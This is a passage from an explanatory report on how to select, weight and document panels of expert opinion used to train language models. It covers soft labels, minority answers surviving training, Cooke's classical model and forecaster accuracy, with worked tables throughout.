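| Academics on the panel | Academics saying yes | Practitioners saying yes | Pooled yes | Yes if the groups had equal weight |
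|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| 25% | 85% | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| 75% | 70% | 10% | 55% | 40% |

The soft label is the same in all three cases, so the model learns the same thing, even though weighting the two groups equally would produce a majority in two cases and a minority in the third. The pooled share gives one equation with three unknowns: the group weight and each group's share. Two unknowns remain even if the weight is known. For example, if half the panel were academics and 55 percent of the whole panel said yes, anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of the academics could have said yes. Adding questions does not help, because each one adds one equation but two new unknowns.

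Keeping each anonymous respondent's answers together would let researchers look for clusters of people who answer alike, as Smart and colleagues did with gun experts, although the clusters might not correspond to professions.

A related problem affects training on choices between two responses, the usual way developers collect feedback. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are at least two types of user, nobody can learn from the choices alone which response is better for users on average. This is because choices reveal strength of preference poorly. Suppose 70 percent of users mildly prefer response A and choose it 73 percent of the time, while the other 30 percent strongly prefer B and choose A only 2 percent of the time. Overall, people choose A about 52 percent of the time, as they would if everyone very slightly preferred A. But B is better on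 average for the divided population, because the minority's preference is four times as strong under the standard formula linking choices to preferences.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) offers a way to avoid this result. It treats the time people take to choose as a sign of how strongly they feel, and proves that this can recover the average preference even when each anonymous person makes only one choice. The method would be hard to apply to a policy survey, where a slow answer may mean the respondent stopped to read a paper. It also recovers only the average for the people who took part, so a developer still could not separate academics' preferences from practitioners'.

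### Whether minority answers survive training

Soft labels keep minority answers in the training data, but a model trained on them may still not reproduce those answers. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* using HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of the training posts. The researchers trained one classifier on majority labels and another on soft labels. A third classifier averaged the outputs of 106 predictors, one for each annotator.

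| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts where the prediction matched a minority label | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot recover what majority voting discards, and that the problem has to be fixed when people label the data. However, the first two rows score each model against the majority label, and the third uses only the model's most likely answer. A model that perfectly reproduced a 2 to 1 split would give the minority label a probability of one third. Its most likely answer would still be the majority's, so it would never match the minority in the third row. These three rows therefore cannot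 show whether soft labels preserved minority views. The last row is more informative, because it shows that the soft-label model was less confident when it was wrong about a disputed case.

Three annotators per post are also too few for a good soft label. By the formula above, a share of one third estimated from three people has a standard error of 27 percentage points. In Singh and colleagues' task on logical relations, 100 annotators labelled each pair of sentences, and soft labels raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement from 0.13 to 0.28, a clear improvement but still a weak correlation.

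Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than training on the majority's rating. Averaging the ratings for each response worked almost as well, so the improvement did not come only from having more ratings to train on. They tested whether the responses became less toxic, but not whether the models could report the raters' disagreement.

Another approach is to predict each person's answer separately, as Gordon and colleagues' jury system does. The system draws many juries with the chosen mix of jurors, averages the predicted judgements within each jury and takes the median across juries. A developer who wanted an opinion distribution could keep the jurors' individual predictions instead of the median.

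This approach depends on how predictable the people are, which varies with the subject. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared several such systems on five datasets. Their own system, which sends each case to different parts of the network according to the annotator's demographics, did best for every group on the largest dataset, 107,620 texts that annotators had rated for toxicity. Gordon and colleagues' method was often among the next best but did much worse on that dataset. No system did best on every dataset, and where demographics hardly mattered, an ordinary language model did best. In four of the datasets, at least 85 percent of the test annotators had also appeared in training, so the results are only weak evidence of how well these systems would predict a newcomer to the panel.

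### Answering as a respondent and estimating the shares

A developer can obtain an opinion distribution from a model by having it answer many times as an individual respondent, or by asking it directly for percentages. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared the two using 59 questions on economics from a Pew survey. They tested base models, which have learned only to continue text, and versions of the same models with the later training that turns them into assistants. The figures are average distances from the human answers in percentage points, on the same measure as the worked example for the Clark Center panel:

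| Model | Percentages: base | Percentages: assistant | Individual answers: base | Individual answers: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 21 | 26 | 46 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 28 | 29 | 25 | 37 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 22 | 19 | 27 | 43 |

A model that gave each of the four answers an equal share would be 27 points off, and several of these results are no better than that. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on percentages, was 14 points off. The assistants did badly as individual respondents because their answers were too alike. They also roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. If the same is true for experts, an assistant that played one economist after another would produce a panel with exaggerated differences between camps and too little variety within them.

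The percentages a model states for a group can also contradict the answers it gives as a member of that group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three models about the opinions of people in 66 countries and regions. On 37 percent of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose when answering as a member of the group.

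Suh and colleagues and Jo both trained models using a loss on the probabilities of the answer letters, but a user is more likely to ask in ordinary prose how economists are split. Jo also asked eight open questions, including ones on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no noticeable difference in the model's prose after training. A developer could therefore match a panel's shares almost perfectly on a multiple-choice test without changing the prose users read.

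The order of training may matter as well. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and assistant models on how well they predicted people's decisions in games. Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, where people bluff and retaliate, while assistants did better on one-round games and simple lotteries. The study covered choices rather than opinions, but the results suggest that assistant training can make a model worse at predicting what people do. A developer who trains on a panel first should check that the model still reproduces the panel's shares after the later stages.

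### From annotators to policy experts

None of these experiments trained a model on policy experts' answers. The respondents were members of the public or paid annotators, and some of the feedback was synthetic. The mathematics applies fully to experts' answers too, because the training loss depends only on the share of each answer, not on who gave it. Training on experts' answers would also discard group labels.

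The size of the effects is less certain. Törnberg and colleagues chose questions on which the parties differ most, and a Democrat's view on one is a good guide to their view on the others. Economists' opinions are less tightly linked, since the free-market scale leaves most of the variation in the Clark Center panel's answers unexplained. A lean that a model learns on one subject would therefore probably spread less to others. The panel also offers far fewer training questions than Suh and colleagues had, and the model may already have seen many of the published results.

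Researchers could test this directly with the Clark Center's records. They could divide its members by their position on the free-market scale, train one copy of a model on each half, and compare the copies' answers on statements newer than the model's training data. They should also train copies on two random halves, the control that Törnberg and colleagues lacked. If answers differed no more between the ideological halves than between the random halves, the balance of free-market and interventionist members would matter little for training on such a panel.

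## Ways to select, weight and document a panel

Anyone building a dataset of expert opinion should assume that the panel's composition will affect a model trained on it, at least until someone tests this by training copies of a model on different halves of the Clark Center panel. The builder has to decide whom to invite and how much weight to give each answer, and should record both decisions so that others can change them.

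### Finding respondents

Searching for people who have published on the question is the easiest method for others to repeat, but it is slow because somebody has to read the results. The Harvard centre's staff reviewed 1,180 citations to build one list of gun researchers. At that rate, a dataset covering 100 subjects could require reviewing more than 100,000 citations. The search also misses practitioners who haven't published.

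Peer nomination can find people whom a database misses, such as a civil servant whom every specialist consults. But the result depends on who knows whom. Suppose a field has two schools of thought, and its members name people from their own school nine times out of ten. If the builder starts with members of one school, 90 percent of the people they name will belong to it, and so will 82 percent of the people named in the next round. Further rounds would bring the share close to half, even if the school contained 80 percent of the field. Nomination can therefore ensure that both schools are on a panel, but it is a poor way to estimate their sizes.

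Inviting personal contacts helps response rates. The economists DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, began with more than 600 names, mostly from conference programmes in behavioural economics and related fields. They dropped graduate students and anyone with whom neither of them had a connection, which left 314 people. Of these, 213 (68 percent) completed the survey, compared with 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted about AI. Personal contacts don't explain the whole difference, because DellaVigna and Pope asked for 15 minutes and Karger and colleagues asked for about eight hours. Selecting people this way also excludes strangers and produces a list that nobody else could reproduce.

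Quotas set the number of respondents from each discipline or viewpoint in advance. A quota by discipline stops the field with the most authors from dominating, but there may not be enough people to fill the quota. A random sample needs about 100 people in each group to keep the standard error within 5 percentage points. Berg and colleagues found only 43 economists to invite to their gun survey, so a quota of 100 would have meant accepting people who knew less about guns. A quota by viewpoint (one reading of the legal requirement that American federal committees be "fairly balanced") ensures that the panel includes both sides, but the panel's overall shares cannot show how common each view is.

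An open invitation costs least and can attract people with unusual knowledge, but it is better for collecting arguments than for estimating what share of experts favour a policy. Researchers can't calculate a response rate unless they know who saw the invitation, and a campaign can easily change the result. If 40 of 100 respondents favour a policy and an advocacy group then persuades 50 supporters to take part, support rises from 40 to 60 percent.

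### Counting heads, groups and missing replies

If each respondent gets one vote, a group's weight depends on its size and response rate. Giving each group equal weight removes that influence, but makes the result depend heavily on how the builder defines the groups. Splitting economists into macroeconomists and labour economists, for example, gives economics two votes instead of one.

Karger and colleagues corrected for non-response among their economists. If Berg and colleagues had done the same in their gun survey, each public health researcher who replied would have represented 3.3 people on the invitation list, each criminologist 1.6 and each economist 1.3. This weighting would not have corrected for any differences within a field between those who replied and those who did not.

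Unequal weights also make a panel less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Here w_i is the weight of respondent i. For the gun survey, the correction reduces the effective sample size from 120 to about 103. That loss seems small enough to accept if field is strongly related to opinion, as it was in that survey.

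The job guarantee in the survey on AI's economic effects shows how much the choice can matter. The table pools the answers of the 69 economists, 13.7 percent of whom supported it, and the 401 members of the public, 57.1 percent of whom did:

| Economists' weight | Pooled support |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
| 14.7% (one vote per person) | 51% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% (equal weight per group) | 35% |
| 75% | 25% |
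| 100% | 14% |

The majority disappears when the economists' weight passes 16.4 percent. If every respondent has the same weight, the economists fall just below that point, and ten more economists with the same opinions would have been enough to cross it. Giving each group equal weight also cuts the effective sample from 470 to about 236.

The same check shows that large majorities of both groups favoured retraining displaced workers, so a builder could report majority support without defending any particular weights. Running this check on each question would show where the weights need a justification.

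### Cooke's classical model

Another option is to give more weight to people who have proved accurate. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for questions about nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a volcano on Montserrat. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure in detail.

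The analyst first writes test questions, called seed questions, from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For example, an analyst might ask for the share of unvaccinated children in Europe a month before the World Health Organization publishes it. The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 in most studies.

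For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values over many questions.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. If s_k is the share of true values that fell in interval k, p_k is the share that should have, and M is the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

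2M × Σ s_k × ln(s_k / p_k).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the training loss for soft labels. The calibration score, for which higher is better, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst finds this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst takes the range of values the experts considered plausible, extends it slightly, and measures how much more concentrated each expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that range. If the extended range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages this score over the questions.

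An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. In this invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions and the cutoff is 0.05:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
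| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |

A and B end up with almost the same weight because B's narrower ranges make up for poorer calibration. C's ranges are as narrow as B's, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so C was overconfident. Hanea and Nane suggest a somewhat higher calibration score for a pattern like C's, but their formula gives 0.002. In the usual version, the analyst chooses whichever cutoff gives the combined panel the best score. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, which is linear pooling again.

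Poor calibration is common among experts. Hanea and Nane report that 73 percent of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. They also warn against reading much into small differences in these scores. Two experts could give the same low and high values, and one could still score lower because a few of their middle values fell on the other side of the truth.

### Whether performance weights work

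Analysts rarely learn the true answers to the questions they consult experts about, so they test the weights by setting them with some of the seed questions and scoring the result on the others. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports this test for 49 studies with 530 experts, using 80 percent of the seed questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

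That is strong evidence against pure chance, but the test measured success by the product of calibration and information, which performance weights are designed to raise. Equal weights were better calibrated, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. The advantage of performance weights came from their narrower ranges. Someone planning for rare disasters might reasonably prefer the wider ranges and better calibration of equal weights.

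Earlier tests gave mixed results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that Clemen found performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Those researchers left out one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight when the panel predicts the answer to that same question. The objection seems sound, although Cooke invented the classical model.

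When experts give only a best guess, analysts usually average the guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error of these averages was 1.65 times that of performance-weighted panels. They call this a 65 percent reduction, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a reduction of 39 percent. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already reduced the error by about 32 percent, so most of the gain in simple accuracy came from asking for ranges, which requires no seed questions.

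When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, their medians averaged 533, but the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true figure of 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that experts' errors include so many extreme values that the average may not settle on a stable figure as more forecasts are added. The share of a panel that holds a view is less vulnerable to extreme answers, since one respondent in 100 can move an unweighted share by at most one percentage point.

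### Why accuracy cannot settle a policy preference

The classical model needs true answers to score experts against, so it suits effect estimates that experts can express as numbers. To estimate how a job guarantee would change labour participation, an analyst could ask economists about unpublished results from smaller employment programmes, such as how many people enrolled and how many still had jobs a year later. The experts who did best would then get more weight on the national question.

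The question of whether the government should adopt the guarantee has no true answer against which to test panelists. Weighting their policy preferences by calibration would give good forecasters extra influence over other people's values.

The method has limits even for questions about effects. Skill on the seed questions has to carry over to the real ones, and Hanea and Nane consider past results from a related subject a last resort. The choice of seed questions can also favour a discipline. In a gun survey, public health researchers might get most of the weight if the seed questions are about hospital admissions, and economists might get it if they are about gun prices. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of questions from each discipline, so someone still has to decide which disciplines to include.

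Performance weighting can also hide how the experts divided, which is what a soft label usually represents. In some of the studies that Cooke and colleagues examined, all the weight went to a single expert. That may produce the best available estimate, but it leaves out every other expert's view. A dataset could store the weighted estimate beside the unweighted distribution, clearly labelled as a separate measure. The Clark Center's "agree" and "disagree" answers would not support such an estimate, because the classical model in practice requires numerical ranges.

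### Rank, citations and field as substitutes

Writing seed questions takes time, so a builder may instead give more weight to professors or highly cited authors. DellaVigna and Pope tested whether academic rank and citations predict accuracy. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under 18 conditions, such as a bonus for each 100 points or a donation to charity. Forecasters saw the average scores for three conditions and predicted the other 15.

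The 208 experts who gave complete forecasts missed by 169 points on average. The average of their forecasts missed by about 93 points, or 5 percent of the typical score, and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of five experts reduced the typical error to 114 points, and averaging those of 20 reduced it to 99.

Experts with higher academic standing did not make more accurate predictions. Full professors' errors were 16 points larger than assistant professors', and associate professors' were 24 points larger, although these differences were no longer significant after controls for citations and field. Experts with more citations did not make smaller errors, and neither did behavioural economists compared with psychologists or experts in other fields. Experts who had written a paper on a particular condition's topic were, if anything, slightly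 worse at predicting its result, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 9 points from having written one.

Comparing the experts with other groups gives a more complicated picture:

| Forecasters | Average individual error | Error of the group's average forecast | Rank correlation of the group's average with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 169 | 93 | 0.83 |
| Doctoral students | 168 | 92 | 0.86 |
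| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.95 |

(A rank correlation of 1 means that the forecasts put the conditions in exactly the right order.)

The online workers guessed too low overall but ranked the conditions almost correctly. Lay respondents might therefore be useful for ranking policies even when their estimates of the policies' effects are far off.

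A single test question predicted accuracy better than a curriculum vitae did, especially among non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used people's forecasts of the effect of a simple four-cent bonus as the test. Students whose forecast for that condition was 100 points closer to the truth had errors about 24 points smaller on their other forecasts. The difference was 31 points for online workers and only 10 for experts. The researchers then used this forecast, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of each group. Averaged forecasts from 20 selected students missed by 76 points and those from 20 selected online workers by 81, compared with 101 for 20 unselected experts. Selecting among the experts did not improve their accuracy.

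These results are a good reason not to weight panelists by rank or citations, but a weaker reason to stop requiring credentials for entry. All the experts had already been selected by fairly narrow criteria, so the comparison provides little evidence about how they differ from academics who know nothing about incentives. The task was also artificial. DellaVigna and Pope accept that experts might have an advantage on subjects with more institutional detail, such as health insurance, or when they have more than a few minutes to think.

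Other forecasting research supports the same conclusion. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts over about two decades and reported in 2005 that, on average, they were hardly more accurate than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. He later led the Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency organised. According to Colson and Cooke, the project selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 ordinary citizens based on their performance. DellaVigna and Pope note that, in both the project and their own study, good forecasters were hard to identify from their backgrounds but could be identified from their earlier forecasts. Cooke similarly writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting by experts does not correlate with citations or status.

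The tournament asked about current events, and the organisers could soon check the answers. It is therefore weaker evidence for weighting by track record when the question is what effects a law would have.

### Storing a distribution for each group

A builder who can't justify one set of weights can keep the groups separate. Each question then has a soft label for each group, so the job guarantee has one for economists and another for the public. The training prompt names the group, as in Suh and colleagues' work with Pew's survey data, so that a user can ask about either group. Anyone who wants a pooled figure can calculate it from the stored shares.

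Even when a dataset keeps each expert's labels separate, a model trained on it may not learn to distinguish disagreement between experts from the imprecision of each expert's own estimate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Multi-Expert Interval Targets*, Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues (2026) used satellite images for which up to three national ice services had estimated how much of the sea was frozen. They kept each service's estimate but trained the model on an equal-weight mixture. The model did not reliably make this distinction until they added a training objective for it. They also treat disagreement as undefined, not zero, when only one service labelled an image. Similarly, a policy dataset with answers from only one discipline should record agreement between disciplines as unknown.

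Small groups are an obvious difficulty. If 32 economists split evenly, the standard error of their share is about 9 percentage points, and for a subgroup of four it is 25. The builder can merge very small groups or pull their shares towards the overall figure:

adjusted share = (n × group share + k × overall share) / (n + k)

Here n is the group's size and k controls the strength of the adjustment. If all four members of a group say yes, the overall share is 50 percent and k is 20, the adjusted share is 58 percent. This avoids reporting unanimity based on only four people, but it can hide a real difference, so the dataset should keep the original counts. Small groups are less of a problem when opinions are far apart. If the job guarantee respondents had been random samples, the 43-point gap would have had a standard error of only about 5 points.

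Reporting opinion by group may also encourage stereotyping, since a user who reads that economists oppose a job guarantee may assume that any particular economist does. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that models playing individual respondents already exaggerate differences between groups. Reporting the full distribution helps, because it shows that about one economist in seven supports the guarantee. It is also sensible to define groups by what their members know or do, and to use characteristics such as sex or ethnicity only where they bear on the question. Pooling the groups would avoid the stereotype but would hide a difference that users may need to know about.

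Users might also choose the experts who agree with them. Someone who dislikes gun control could ask only for economists' views, and someone who favours it could ask only for public health researchers' views. To limit this, a model could show every relevant group before letting the user select one, and state the range of results that different weights would produce. A determined user could still choose only agreeable experts, but a single pooled figure also depends on somebody's choice of experts, which readers cannot see or reverse.

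User choice should still have limits. A menu that presented cardiologists and transplant surgeons as equally qualified to say whether a vaccine causes heart problems would mislead people. The builder is still responsible for deciding who is qualified to answer a question about effects, and for the answer users get when they ask only what "experts" think.

### What the documentation should state

The minimum is whatever another person would need to judge the panel and recalculate its results with different weights. The economists' answers on the job guarantee can serve as an example:

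| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer options | Whether the United States should offer a federally funded job paying at least $15 an hour to anyone who wants one; "adopt with minor changes" counts as support |
| Type of question | Policy preference |
| Dates of the answers | October 2025 to February 2026 |
| Sampling frame | Doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist, and either 300 citations or a post at a top-100 institution |
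| Organisers and payment | Forecasting Research Institute; $100 an hour |
| Invitations and replies | 4,866 experts contacted across the professions; 147 finished, of whom the researchers removed 26; 69 economists remained |
| Answers by group | 13.7% in favour, 56.8% opposed, 29.5% neither |
| Weights | Economists reweighted by experience and continent; not pooled with other groups |

When documenting invitations, the builder should ideally report a separate response rate for each profession, since a combined rate can hide a very low one among economists. The builder should also explain how they treated missing replies and "no opinion" answers, and disclose any stake the organisers have in the result. If respondents later revise their answers, or a court suspends a committee's vote, the builder should add a dated note to the record.

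Publishing individual answers with names removed would let researchers look for camps that the builder did not think of, but it can also reveal who gave the answers. In the gun survey, only four of the economists worked outside the United States, so a colleague might recognise one of them from a record that gave discipline and country. The builder of a small panel could publish the counts for each group and share individual answers only with researchers who agree to keep them confidential.
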